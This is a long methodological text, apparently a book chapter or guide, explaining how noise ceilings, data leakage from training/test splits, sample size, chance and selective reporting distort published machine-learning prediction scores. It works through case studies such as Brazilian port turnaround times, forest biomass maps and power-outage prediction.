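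Suppose instead that 1% of the recorded outcomes contain typing errors with an SD of 10. These errors raise the model's mean squared error from 0.2 to 1.2 and the variance of the outcome from 1 to 2, so R² falls from 0.80 to 1 − 1.2/2 = 0.40. Removing them restores it to 0.80. The phrase "removed outliers" in a paper, without further detail, could describe either kind of removal.

Filtering on something other than the outcome can change the score as much. Burke and colleagues compared satellite estimates of maize yields in Kenya with farmers' reports. The squared correlation was 0.20 across 386 fields and 0.39 across a set of 72, apparently the larger fields. A small error in a field's position or area matters less when the field is large. The higher score may be a fairer measure of the method, but it is weak evidence of accuracy on small fields. Readers should also check whether they could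 apply the same filter to new cases, which is possible with field size but not with a yield that nobody has measured yet.

### Estimating a ceiling

The simplest way to estimate a noise ceiling is to measure the same cases twice. If the errors are independent and equally large both times, the correlation between the two sets of measurements is V / (V + s²), which is also the highest possible R² against one of them. Statisticians call this correlation the reliability. For an average of n measurements, the Spearman–Brown formula converts a single measurement's reliability r into

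ceiling = n × r / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With r = 0.80 and n = 5, the formula gives 0.95, as before. Researchers with many repeats often split them in half, correlate the averages of the two halves and apply the formula with n = 2.

In the French Guiana study, the squared correlation between average biomass in the training plots and in the test plots was 0.67 for areas of 10–50 km² and 0.93 for larger areas. Taking square roots gives reliabilities of about 0.82 and 0.96. Sampling error alone would therefore have limited a perfect map's R² to roughly 0.82 in the smaller areas.

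The highest correlation a model can reach is the square root of the highest R² it can reach. With a reliability of 0.80, a perfect model has an R² of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.89. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, cite earlier work showing that researchers often use the reliability itself as the limit on the correlation, which makes their models look closer to perfect than they are.

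Repeated measurements can also give a misleading ceiling. Xia and colleagues estimated ceilings by using the mean of each group of repeated drug tests to predict the individual results, which gave an R² of 0.81 for one project, GDSC. But each GDSC group had only two results, so each result made up half of the mean used to predict it. This halves the apparent error variance, and correcting for it lowers the ceiling to about 0.62. Errors that recur in both measurements also make the estimated ceiling too high, because they look like real differences between cases. If the true value changed between the two measurements, the estimate will usually be too low.

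When a study has no repeat measurements, the size of the error has to be estimated from another source. Crusius and colleagues prefer, in order, errors reported for the individual data points, errors reported for the specific laboratory test, differences between duplicates in the raw data, and comparisons between laboratories. The ceiling on R² is then 1 − s²/SD², where s is the standard deviation of the error and SD is the standard deviation of the recorded test results. If the error can only be narrowed to a plausible range, it is better to calculate the ceiling at both ends. With a recorded SD of 100 and an error SD between 20 and 40, the ceiling is between 0.84 and 0.96.

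When a published score is better than the ceiling, the score or the ceiling may be wrong. For a dataset on how easily drugs pass through a layer of intestinal cells, Crusius and colleagues calculated that a perfect model would have an MAE of 0.34, but the best published model had 0.27. They suggest that such models may be fitting noise. Fitting noise could lower the error on separate test data only if the training and test values shared some of their measurement errors. It seems at least as likely that the measurement error was overestimated.

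Burke and colleagues recommend collecting a small, very accurate test set when the size of the errors is unknown, since testing needs far fewer cases than training. If that isn't possible, researchers can find a third variable that should be related to the outcome and check whether it correlates as strongly with the predictions as with the recorded values. In Uganda, fertiliser use and soil quality correlated about as strongly with satellite estimates of yield as with crop cuts, so the estimates and the crop cuts were probably about equally noisy. This check doesn't give a ceiling on the score, and it can make a model look more accurate than it is if the model has picked up the third variable directly from the images.

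## How the data were divided into training and test sets

A study that predicts flat prices might have data on several flats in each building. If the researchers split the flats at random, most test flats will have neighbours from the same building in the training set. If they hold out whole buildings instead, none will, so the test is harder even though the data and the method are the same.

To see how much harder, divide the variance of prices into a part that the inputs explain anywhere (30%), a part that all flats in a building share, such as its view and upkeep (50%), and a part peculiar to each flat (20%). With enough neighbours in the training set, a flexible model can learn each building's price level, so

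R² with neighbours in training = 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80

R² for new buildings = 0.30

The year of construction and the distance to the nearest station may be enough for the model to identify a building, even without its name.

A split gives a useful score if it matches how people will use the model. Someone valuing other flats in the same buildings as the training data should expect a score of about 0.80, while someone valuing flats in buildings that were not in the training data should expect about 0.30.

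| Split | What goes into the test set | Use that it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Rows picked by chance | Filling gaps among cases like those in training |
| Grouped | All rows for some buildings, patients or ships | Predicting for new buildings, patients or ships |
| Spatially blocked | Whole areas, sometimes with an empty buffer around them | Predicting where there are no data |
| Forward in time | Everything after a certain date | Forecasting |

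Researchers can also split the data by both year and location. A model that will forecast next year's prices in a new city needs to be tested on data from a later year and a different city than its training data.

### Kinds of leakage

Leakage occurs when a split or an input gives the model information that it wouldn't have in its intended use, which makes the score too high. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected 20 reviews that had found errors in a total of 329 papers using machine learning, across 17 fields. The 11 reviews that give the number of papers they examined found problems in 297 of 487. The share for science as a whole may well be lower, since people tend to review a literature when they already suspect problems.

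Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types. Four occur when researchers fail to keep training and test data apart: they have no test set, prepare the data using both sets, choose the inputs using both sets, or leave duplicates in both. A fifth occurs when the model uses an input it shouldn't have, such as a patient's blood-pressure medication when predicting high blood pressure. In the other three, the test set doesn't suit the claim because it predates some of the training data, contains cases related to those in the training set, or comes from an unrepresentative sample.

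A better split can prevent only some of these errors. For example, holding out whole hospitals won't help if the medication is still among the inputs.

### The Brazilian port studies

Two studies used records from Brazil's national waterway agency to predict how long ships stay in port, and one of them, by Rao and colleagues, reported an R² of 0.829. *Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports* audits the data behind both studies. Because the data contained duplicates, the Brazilian port model lost most of its R² under a stricter split.

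The agency keeps one table of berthings, each a single visit by a ship to a berth, and another of cargo, with a row for each load. The published file joins them, so it repeats a berthing for every load. Its 153,331 rows describe only 2,074 berthings, with an average of 74 rows per berthing and a maximum of 1,183. In all but one berthing, every row gives the same length of stay.

Rao and colleagues trained their model on a random 80% of the rows and tested it on the rest. When the auditors repeated this split, 1,597 of the 1,644 berthings in the test set (97%) also had rows in the training set, so the training data already included the correct answers for those berthings.

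The auditors then ran three experiments to measure the effect. They began with a lookup table that returned the average stay of training rows with the same port, berth and mooring date. It had an R² of 0.995 and an RMSE of 1.77 hours. When the auditors kept all the rows of each berthing together in either the training set or the test set, its R² fell to about 0.

Rao and colleagues had removed the exact dates from their model's inputs, so it couldn't have reached 0.995. The auditors therefore trained a random forest on the inputs that Rao and colleagues describe. Its average R² over 25 random splits of the rows was 0.821, almost the same as the published figure. When they tested the same kind of forest on berthings that were absent from its training data, the average fell to 0.204.

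The score of 0.204 is a poor guide to how predictable the stays are. It varied a lot between splits, with a standard deviation of 0.144. A lookup table that used only the berth, one of the forest's inputs, scored 0.32 on unseen berthings. The forest may have done worse because it had learned to recognise individual berthings instead of general patterns. The auditors later built a model from seven years of records, with one row per berthing and only inputs available before the ship arrives. Its R² was about 0.63.

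Even this can't be compared directly with 0.829. The published file contains no stay longer than 202 hours, while about 9% of berthings in the agency's full records for 2018 lasted over 200 hours. The new model's test berthings also came from the same seven years as its training berthings, so the score may overstate how well the model would predict next year's stays.

Other researchers had by then cited the Brazilian results in a survey of 124 papers on seaport operations and in studies of ports in Hong Kong, South Korea and elsewhere. According to the auditors, none of them had examined the source data. An R² of about 0.83 had become a reference point for what is possible on this kind of task, so a careful new study with an R² of 0.6 would have seemed worse than existing work.

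### Power cuts in new states and new storms

In *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026) predicted the number of customers without power in each county along the US East Coast on 28 days of widespread outages. Their data had no such duplicates, but neighbouring counties in the same storm have similar weather and damage. They used the same algorithm with a random split, a split by state and a split by event.

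They also compared three sets of inputs: weather records alone, weather records plus tree density, and the output of Prithvi, a neural network that NASA and IBM trained on global weather data. The table shows the average MAE, in customers.

| Inputs | Random split | New state | New event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 1,807 | 2,186 | 2,766 |
| Weather and tree density | 1,796 | 2,235 | 2,675 |
| Prithvi | 1,720 | 2,530 | 3,347 |

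Compared with the random split, errors were 21% to 47% larger for new states and 49% to 95% larger for new events. Some of the increase for states may come from the averaging, which counts each state equally no matter how few counties it has.

For new events, none of the models was meaningfully better than a baseline that predicted the same average number for every county. But that baseline is hard to beat because Essus and colleagues calculated the average from the test event itself. Nobody would know that average before the storm, so the models might still be of some use to a power company.

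The choice of outcome also mattered. The number of customers without power depends heavily on a county's population, which a model can learn for counties in its training data. When Essus and colleagues predicted the percentage of customers instead, the MAE was about 6 percentage points both under the random split and for new states. It rose to about 8 or 9 points for new events, and the models consistently beat the baseline only for hurricanes.

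Their list of earlier studies shows that the type of split alone isn't enough to rank published scores. A study with a random split had an R² of 0.48, while a group of studies that held out whole storms had values of up to 0.8. Holding out whole storms is the stricter test, but those studies also predicted the logarithm of the outage count, in hand-picked parts of New England, with data on 373 storms.

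### Maps of forests and soil life

Map-makers face a similar problem because nearby places tend to be alike, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) studied its effect on maps of forest biomass in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They averaged inventory data on 11.8 million trees in central Africa into about 60,000 one-kilometre squares, then trained a random forest to predict biomass from satellite images, climate and terrain.

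When Ploton and colleagues split the squares into ten random folds, R² was 0.53 and the RMSE was 56.5 tonnes per hectare. They then grouped the squares into 44 geographical clusters and held out one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14 and the RMSE rose to 77.5. Predicting the training mean for every square gave an RMSE of 82, so the model's squared error was only about 11% lower than that baseline's.

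They also measured how accuracy changed with distance from the training data. For each of 1,000 test squares, they removed all training squares within a given radius of it and refitted the model. R² was 0.50 with no squares removed, about 0.15 with a radius of 50 km, and almost zero beyond 100 km.

The model seems to have relied mainly on location. A second model given only each square's coordinates was about as accurate at every distance. When Ploton and colleagues predicted the coordinates from the satellite and environmental data, the typical error was only about 25 km. The data therefore roughly identified each square's location, so the model could predict its biomass from that of nearby training squares.

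*Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites similar results by Ludwig and colleagues for two global maps, one of the abundance of nematodes (tiny soil worms) and one of specific leaf area (the area of a leaf relative to its weight).

| Outcome | R², random split | R², groups or areas held out |
|---|---|---|
| Ships' length of stay | 0.82 | 0.20 |
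| Specific leaf area | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Forest biomass | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Nematode abundance | 0.46 | 0.19 |

Each of these drops is larger than the 0.15 gap between the two published studies with R² values of 0.85 and 0.70. If the 0.85 came from a random split and the 0.70 from new regions, the second model could easily be more accurate in a new region. But the drops range from 0.27 to 0.62, so there is again no standard amount to subtract from a random-split score.

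*Investigation of a Data Split Strategy Involving the Time Axis* (2022) compares random and forward-in-time splits for predicting the side effects of drugs. Random splits usually gave higher scores, but for one of the nine input datasets, the forward split gave higher scores with all six methods.

### Is spatial blocking too pessimistic?

Results like those of Ploton and colleagues led many ecologists to recommend spatial blocking for all maps. Wadoux and colleagues disagreed in their 2021 paper *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They objected that blocking tests the model far from its training data, even if most of the map is close to a training point. The measured errors are then larger than those on the actual map.

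They prefer to test a map at locations drawn at random from the whole mapped area, because the average error at those locations is an unbiased estimate of the average error across the map, whether or not nearby places are alike. Without such a sample, they consider random cross-validation a possible substitute, but they would avoid spatial cross-validation altogether.

Wadoux and colleagues supported this with a simulation of forest biomass in the Amazon basin. According to Linnenbrink and colleagues, spatial blocking greatly overstated the errors when the training points were scattered at random or nearly so, while random cross-validation greatly understated them when the points were clustered. The second result agrees with what Ploton and colleagues found using forest plots in dense clusters with large gaps between them.

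So the answer depends on how far the map's locations are from the training data. Ploton and colleagues' R² values of 0.50, 0.15 and 0 for squares close to the training data, about 50 km away and over 100 km away make this concrete. Suppose 70% of a map is in the first zone, 20% in the second and 10% in the third, and biomass varies equally in all three. The R² for the whole map is then

0.7 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.38

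If the shares are 10%, 30% and 60% instead, it is about 0.10. In both cases, random cross-validation would give about 0.5 and blocking by the 44 clusters would give 0.14, so the random split is closer for the first map and the blocked split is closer for the second.

Blocks and buffers also leave less data for training, which could lower the score by itself. Ratsakatika, Zotta and colleagues (2026) checked this while mapping old-growth forest in Romania, in *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage*. Their accuracy score runs from 0.21 for guessing to 1 for a perfect map. Removing training parcels within 10 km of the test area lowered their best model's score from 0.84 to 0.73. Removing half of all training parcels at random lowered it by less than 0.04, so losing nearby parcels probably mattered much more than having less data.

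### Matching the test to the map

Milà and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the split should copy the distances at which the model will have to predict. Linnenbrink and colleagues use a version of this called k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching, or kNNDM. It works as follows:

1. For every location on the map, find the distance to the nearest training point.
2. Divide the training points into folds.
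3. For every point in a fold, find the distance to the nearest point in the other folds.
4. Choose the folds that make the second set of distances as similar as possible to the first.

If the training points cover the map evenly, the resulting folds are close to random ones. If the points are clustered and much of the map is far from them, the folds look more like spatial blocks.

Linnenbrink and colleagues tested kNNDM by extending Wadoux and colleagues' simulation. They knew the simulated biomass everywhere, so they could compare each method's estimated RMSE with the true RMSE. They placed the training points in four ways: at random, with some areas left out, in clusters, and entirely outside the region to be mapped. They repeated each design 100 times.

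Random cross-validation gave a fair estimate of accuracy only in the first design and overestimated it in the others. Spatial blocks underestimated accuracy when the points were spread at random. kNNDM was reliable in the first three designs. For the new region, even kNNDM and spatial blocks overestimated accuracy, because some of the conditions there didn't occur in the training data. The estimates improved when Linnenbrink and colleagues counted only the parts of the map where conditions resembled those in the training data, which they call the area of applicability.

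Distance isn't the only thing that can differ between a sample and a map. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, proposed a method that also accounts for conditions such as population density. They call it target-weighted cross-validation. It tests the model at many points, with buffers of different sizes around them, and then gives each squared error a weight:

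estimated MSE = Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)², where the weights wᵢ add up to 1

The tests are weighted to match the map. If 60% of the map is far from any training point but only 20% of the tests are, those tests get three times their usual weight. The weighting also matches the shares of the map with low and high population density.

In Brenning and Suesse's simulations, kNNDM removed the bias when the training points were clustered, but not when the sample contained too many points from one end of an environmental gradient. Target weighting and a related method that estimates the weights statistically nearly removed it in both cases. Both teams designed simulations in which their preferred method did well, although Brenning and Suesse found similar results on a benchmark adapted from Milà and colleagues.

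They also applied the method to a map of nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, across Germany. Half of the 503 monitoring stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution is harder to predict, but most of the map is rural. The weighted estimates of RMSE were typically 15% to 35% lower than the other estimates, which suggests that even random cross-validation had overstated the map's errors. R² may not have improved in the same way, because pollution also varies less in the countryside.

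Nobody knows the true error of the German map, and the weighted estimate depends heavily on the few rural stations. Brenning and Suesse calculate that the weighted estimate is only as precise as an unweighted estimate from 63 stations. Weighting also can't correct the estimate for places that have no comparable stations in the sample.

Another reason to treat cross-validated scores with caution is that they may not reflect accuracy in a different period. In *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling*, Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2025) predicted where a small gentian grows in Norway and Sweden, and compared cross-validated scores from 2003–2018 with scores on data from 1994–2002. The best results came from blocks of 422 km, the distance at which autocorrelation faded, and from folds that grouped sites by climate and soil. Even with these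 methods, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only about 0.5.

### Does the order of the models change?

Leakage would matter less for choosing a method if it raised every model's score equally. Mohamed and Gong (2026), in *A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction*, found some support for this. They mapped fine particles (PM2.5) in California from 1,013 low-cost sensors. One of their five models used kriging alone, and the other four combined a kriging estimate with readings from neighbouring sensors.

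| Model | RMSE, random folds | RMSE, spatial blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector regression | 0.082 | 0.12 |
| Linear regression | 0.083 | 0.18 |
| Random forest | 0.099 | 0.14 |
| Neural network | 0.099 | 0.22 |
| Kriging alone | 0.408 | 0.53 |

The best model and the two worst ranked the same with random folds and with spatial blocks, but linear regression and random forest changed places. Mohamed and Gong's conclusion that the order of the models stayed the same is therefore only partly correct. Linear regression was within 1% of the best model with random folds, but with spatial blocks its RMSE was 50% higher than the best model's.

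The ranking changed more clearly in the power-cut study. Prithvi's inputs gave the lowest MAE under the random split, but the highest when the model was tested on new states and on new events. Essus and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted because Prithvi supplies 2,560 numbers for each place and time. That many numbers could also make it easy for the model to identify a particular county or storm.

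*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) compared many methods on eight industrial datasets, including data on house prices, loan defaults and delivery times. The methods ranked differently when the test data came from a later period than when the data were split at random, and XGBoost's lead was smaller with the later test data. In the Romanian forests, the best set of satellite inputs led the other two by 0.08 without a buffer but by only 0.03 to 0.04 with a 10 km buffer, which is small enough to be due to chance.

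Leakage may raise the scores of flexible models most because they are better at memorising individual cases. In the Brazilian port data, Rao and colleagues reported an R² of 0.83 for random forest and 0.56 for a linear model. The auditors think part of this gap came from the repeated berthings. It could also reflect real patterns that a linear model can't capture, but a flexible model's large lead is weak evidence of such patterns when the test set contains near-copies of training cases.

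Researchers also split the earlier data to tune a model, and a random split can be reasonable there even if the final test uses later data. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025), random splits for tuning performed about as well as a new time-based method, though less consistently. The term "random split" in a paper may therefore refer only to the tuning stage.

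### Signs of leakage in a paper

Readers can often find warning signs without rerunning anything:

- The data have many more rows than independent cases. The Brazilian file had 74 rows for every berthing. Repeated scans of a patient or several households in a village raise the same question, and the paper should say that it kept each group together.
- The researchers split the data at random although the cases have dates or locations. This is common even in standard test collections. Of 100 datasets that Rubachev and colleagues examined, 11 had leakage, including well-known ones on electricity prices and bicycle hire. Another problem was that 53 might have changed over time, but only 15 had the dates needed for a forward split.
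- An input becomes known only after the moment of prediction. The berth was the most important input in Rao and colleagues' model, but a port assigns it when the ship moors. They also didn't name the 24 columns they used. The published file includes waiting and operating times that add up exactly to the length of stay, so anyone reusing it could include the answer by accident.
- The researchers filled in missing values, balanced the classes or chose the inputs before they split the data. Each of these steps can carry information from the test set into training.
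- A model with only coordinates or identity codes does about as well as the full model. Few papers report this check, but it is very informative when they do.
- An input calculated from other cases' outcomes improves the score by a surprising amount. In the PM2.5 study, predictions from kriging had a correlation of 0.79 with the readings, and a regression on neighbouring sensors had 0.77. A regression with both reached 0.98. Since kriging also relies on nearby sensors, it would be worth checking that the kriging step left out the readings of the test sensors.
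- The score is higher than the noise ceiling, or much higher than anything similar studies have achieved.

A paper with none of these signs can still have leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies that predict civil wars, a field in which complex models seemed far better than logistic regression, a much older method. Every paper that claimed this advantage had leakage, and correcting it removed any substantial advantage. None of the errors was visible in the papers' text, so Kapoor and Narayanan had to find them in the code and data. They propose that researchers publish a "model info sheet" with each model, explaining why each type of leakage is absent.

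## Sample size, chance and selective reporting

Two studies can sample the same population, split their data properly and fit the same kind of model, yet publish different scores. One may have had more training cases or, by chance, an easier test set. Researchers also rarely publish every score they calculate.

### The number of training cases

A regression estimates its coefficients from a limited number of cases, and mistakes in the coefficients add to its errors on new cases. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, derives a formula for how much this lowers R² in ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear regression. The formula is for leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each case takes a turn as the test set:

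expected R² ≈ (nψ − 1) / (n − 1)

ψ = ρ² − (1 − ρ²)(p + 1) / [(n − p − 1) × D*]

Here ρ² is the population R², the share of the variance that the regression would explain if it had the exact coefficients. With n cases and p predictors, the regression has p + 1 coefficients, including the intercept. The term subtracted from ρ² is the loss in R² from estimating these coefficients. The loss is larger when the outcome is noisier (1 − ρ²) or there are more coefficients, and smaller when there are more cases beyond the number of coefficients (n − p − 1). The design efficiency factor D* is between 0 and 1 and equals 1 for perfectly balanced data.

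Suppose ρ² is 0.30, there are ten predictors and the data are balanced. With 100 cases, ψ = 0.30 − 0.70 × 11/89 = 0.213, and the expected R² is (21.3 − 1)/99 = 0.21. The expected R² is 0.29 with 1,000 cases and −0.14 with 30. With 30 cases, the regression would therefore usually predict less accurately than the mean, even though the predictors are informative.

D* depends on leverage, which measures how unusual a case's inputs are. If a few cases have very high leverage, the remaining cases give little information about them, and D* falls. For 100 cases and ten predictors, Tipton finds an average D* of about 0.75 with skewed predictors and 0.55 if the predictors are also strongly correlated with each other. In the example, the expected R² would fall from 0.21 to 0.18 with the first value and to 0.13 with the second.

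The formula assumes that cases are independent and that outcomes are equally noisy throughout the data. It was very accurate in Tipton's simulations except when there were few cases or nearly as many coefficients as cases. It doesn't apply to random forests or neural networks. For those models, a paper can show the effect of training size by reporting scores for several training sizes.

Tipton applied the formula to data from Stachl and colleagues, who had tried to predict personality from 1,821 measures of smartphone use. Tipton used data on 620 people and one trait, sociability. For 100 randomly selected measures, Tipton estimated a population R² of 0.13, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.20. But D* was only 0.35, because most measures were very skewed and many had long runs of identical values where the median replaced missing data. At that D*, ordinary regression would need a population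 R² of at least 0.36 to be expected to predict better than the mean.

The model's actual R² was −0.17. Transforming the measures to follow a bell curve raised D* to 0.96 and R² to about 0. Ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, reached an R² of 0.08 even without the transformation. All three R² values come from the same people and the same 100 measures.

With all 1,821 measures, ridge regression had an R² of 0.09, but Tipton estimates that the measures explain about 22% of the variance in the population. A low published score can therefore result from too little data rather than an unpredictable outcome.

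### How precise is a published R²?

A score also depends on which cases end up in the test set by chance. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, trained a model to distinguish depressed patients from healthy people by their brain scans. They tested it on random groups drawn from 300 people it had not seen, half of them patients. The same model classified between 35% and 95% of people correctly in groups of 20, and between 51% and 79% in groups of 100.

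The number of training cases mattered much less in Flint and colleagues' study. When they kept the test set at 300 people and varied the training set, accuracy stopped improving at about 30 training cases. More training data therefore doesn't always bring the gain seen in Tipton's example.

For R², Hawinkel and colleagues derive a standard error, which is the typical amount by which the score would vary between samples. With MSE for the model's mean squared error and MST for the baseline's, its square is approximately

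[Var(MSE) − 2(1 − R²) × Cov(MSE, MST) + (1 − R²)² × Var(MST)] / MST²

The covariance, Cov(MSE, MST), matters because the same cases determine both the model's error (MSE) and the baseline's error (MST). If a test set happens to include a few mansions, both errors tend to rise, so their ratio changes less than either does. For an R² of 0.50 on 100 cases with bell-shaped errors, the standard error is 0.07, but leaving out the covariance would give 0.10.

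If the predictions and errors follow bell curves and are unrelated to each other, the correlation between MSE and MST is 1 − R². The formula then simplifies to

standard error = √[4R²(1 − R²)² / n]

where n is the number of test cases. Archer, Snell and colleagues, in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, use this version to plan tests of medical models. It works reasonably well with more than about 50 cases, and a reader needs only the published R² and n to use it. The 95% interval is roughly the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

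Many studies have test sets too small to give precise scores. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of back pain with an R² of 0.40 on 53 people and a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.60. Riley and colleagues calculate that an interval 0.10 wide would require 886 people.

The short formula treats the model as fixed, so it can understate the uncertainty of cross-validated scores, which also depend on the training cases. Hawinkel and colleagues predicted the number of seeds on 62 rapeseed plants from the activity of 5,000 genes, with an R² of 0.42. Their method gives a standard error of 0.20, while the short formula gives 0.10. Their simulations suggest that their method sometimes overstates the uncertainty, so the true standard error may be between the two values.

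Uncertainty is simpler to calculate for MAE because it is an average. The standard error of MAE is the standard deviation of the absolute errors divided by √n. For bell-shaped errors and 100 test cases, the 95% interval extends about 15% either side of the MAE.

### When test cases are not independent

These formulas count every test case as a separate piece of evidence. But if a model misjudges one household in a village, it will often misjudge the neighbours too. For groups of m cases, the effective number of cases is roughly

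n / [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

where ICC, the intraclass correlation, is here the share of the variation in squared errors that lies between groups. Suppose a test set has 1,000 households, 20 from each of 50 villages, and the ICC is 0.3. The effective number is 1,000/6.7, or about 150. For an R² of 0.70, the 95% interval widens from about ±0.03 to ±0.08.

The Brazilian port data has many rows per berthing, so a standard error based on the number of rows would have been much too small even without leakage. Daily forecasts have the same problem, because a model that misses the start of an epidemic wave will probably be wrong for several days in a row.

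### Could the gap between two scores be chance?

If two studies have separate test sets, the standard error of the gap between their scores is

√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. The table applies the short formula to the two studies with R² values of 0.85 and 0.70.

| Test cases in each study | Standard error of 0.85 | Standard error of 0.70 | 95% interval for the gap of 0.15 |
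|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.039 | 0.071 | −0.01 to 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.050 | 0.04 to 0.26 |
| 400 | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

With 50 test cases each, the gap between the two scores could just about be due to chance. With 100 each, it probably isn't, even though the scores' own intervals still overlap slightly (0.80 to 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.80). Checking whether those intervals overlap is therefore too strict a test. An interval for the gap that excludes zero rules out only sampling chance, and the gap may still come from differences in the spread of the outcome or in how the researchers split the data.

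Hawinkel and colleagues predicted leaf width with an R² of 0.72 in rapeseed and 0.49 in maize, using about 60 plants of each. The standard errors were 0.07 and 0.21, so the gap of 0.23 has a standard error of 0.22 and could easily be due to chance. A review table without standard errors would make leaf width look much more predictable in rapeseed than in maize.

When two scores come from the same cases, they tend to rise and fall together. The variance of the difference between them is then the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, but papers rarely report the covariance.

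### Choosing the best of many results

When researchers try many models and report the one with the highest test score, that score tends to overstate the model's accuracy because it is partly due to chance. Suppose they test 20 models on the same 100 cases, and all 20 have a true R² of 0.70. Each score has a standard error of 0.05. If the scores were independent, the best would average about 0.79. Scores from the same cases are usually correlated, which reduces the bias. With a correlation of 0.8, the best would average 0.74. With the same correlation and 1,000 test cases, it would average 0.71.

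Reporting the best test score from many models tends to overstate accuracy. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the model with training data alone and then scoring it once on the test set. Reporting the best of many random splits causes the same bias. For instance, the lowest RMSE from Topaloglu and colleagues' 1,000 splits partly reflects a lucky split.

Medicine has large-scale evidence of this kind of selection. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, extracted 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of medical papers. Researchers often call a model "good" or "excellent" if its AUC passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. The study found more values just above these thresholds, and fewer just below them, than a smooth curve would give.

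Some researchers may reanalyse their data until their scores pass a threshold, for example by trying different random seeds or removing cases that are hard to predict. The pattern was similar in *PLOS ONE*, which welcomes negative results, so journals' preference for high scores probably doesn't fully explain it.

### Favourable datasets

Researchers can also choose which datasets to report. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ranked 13 forecasting methods by their percentage error on standard datasets. They then looked for small sets of datasets that favoured each method.

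By choosing which four datasets to report, a common number in prediction papers, researchers could make 46% of the methods look like the best and place 77% in the top three. With three datasets, the shares were 54% and 92%. With six, 77% of the methods could still reach the top three. One neural network, TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, but could come first on a set of six chosen to favor it.

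These figures show how much selection could distort a ranking, not how often researchers deliberately choose datasets to favour a method. Someone might choose four datasets for convenience and happen to favour one method, and readers can't tell from the published scores whether that was deliberate.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows how selective reporting can make a bad method look good. Its deliberately bad example for classifying time series deletes the first quarter of every series before comparing them. This did not help across the whole archive, but it beat the standard method on all 20 datasets in a hand-picked subset.

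### Weak competitors

Comparing models within one paper avoids many of the problems of comparing scores across papers, but the comparison is fair only if the researchers make a reasonable effort to tune every model. They may spend weeks tuning their own model and run the others with default settings.

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined papers that use machine learning to solve equations for the motion of fluids. These papers compare speed instead of R² or MAE, but the problem is the same. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) used a weak comparator. Some compared a fast, rough machine-learning solution with a slow, very accurate standard one, although the standard method could also have run faster with less accuracy. Others chose an inefficient standard method.

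McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods. In seven, the standard method outperformed the machine-learning one. In another, the speed-up fell from about 1,000 times to seven times. They concentrated on highly cited papers and simpler equations, so the share of reversals might differ in the rest of the field.

Readers can check whether a paper tuned a competing model well by looking up that model's score in other papers that used the same dataset and split. If a random forest has an R² of 0.60 in a paper that promotes a neural network, but 0.72 in other papers, the researchers promoting the neural network probably didn't tune the random forest well.

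### Results that stay unpublished

Suppose a model has a true R² of 0.50, many teams test it, and only scores above 0.60 are likely to be published. With 50 test cases, about 16% of the teams would score above 0.60 by chance, and their scores would average about 0.65. With 500 test cases, fewer than one team in 1,000 would score that high. The published literature would then consist almost entirely of small studies with scores that are too high.

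McGreivy and Hakim found signs that researchers leave out unfavourable results. Of the 76 papers that claimed their method was faster or needed less computation, 80% said so in the abstract. Of 60 papers on a method widely known to be slower than standard ones, only 8% mentioned the comparison in the abstract and only 12% reported it anywhere.

The problems in this section tend to leave different patterns in a table of published scores:

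| Problem | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| Too little training data | Scores rise with the number of training cases, most steeply among small studies |
| Small test sets | Small studies' scores scatter widely, both above and below those of large studies |
| Best of many results, or poor results unpublished | Small studies have high scores and few low ones, so the average falls as studies get larger |
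| Aiming for a threshold | Scores cluster just above round numbers |
| Favourable datasets | A method does best in the paper that introduced it and worse on datasets that other researchers chose |
| Weak competitors | An established method scores lower in papers promoting a rival than in other papers on the same data |

### Why do larger studies report lower accuracy?

More training data should raise accuracy or leave it unchanged, so lower accuracy in larger studies is suspicious. Brain-scan studies of psychiatric disorders show this pattern. Flint and colleagues cite an analysis by Neuhaus and Popescu in which the correlation between sample size and accuracy was −0.34 for schizophrenia, −0.32 for depression and −0.43 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. They also describe a competition in which 49 teams tried to identify depression from scans of 2,240 people. The teams achieved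 60% to 65% accuracy on a large test set, while many smaller studies had reported 80% or more.

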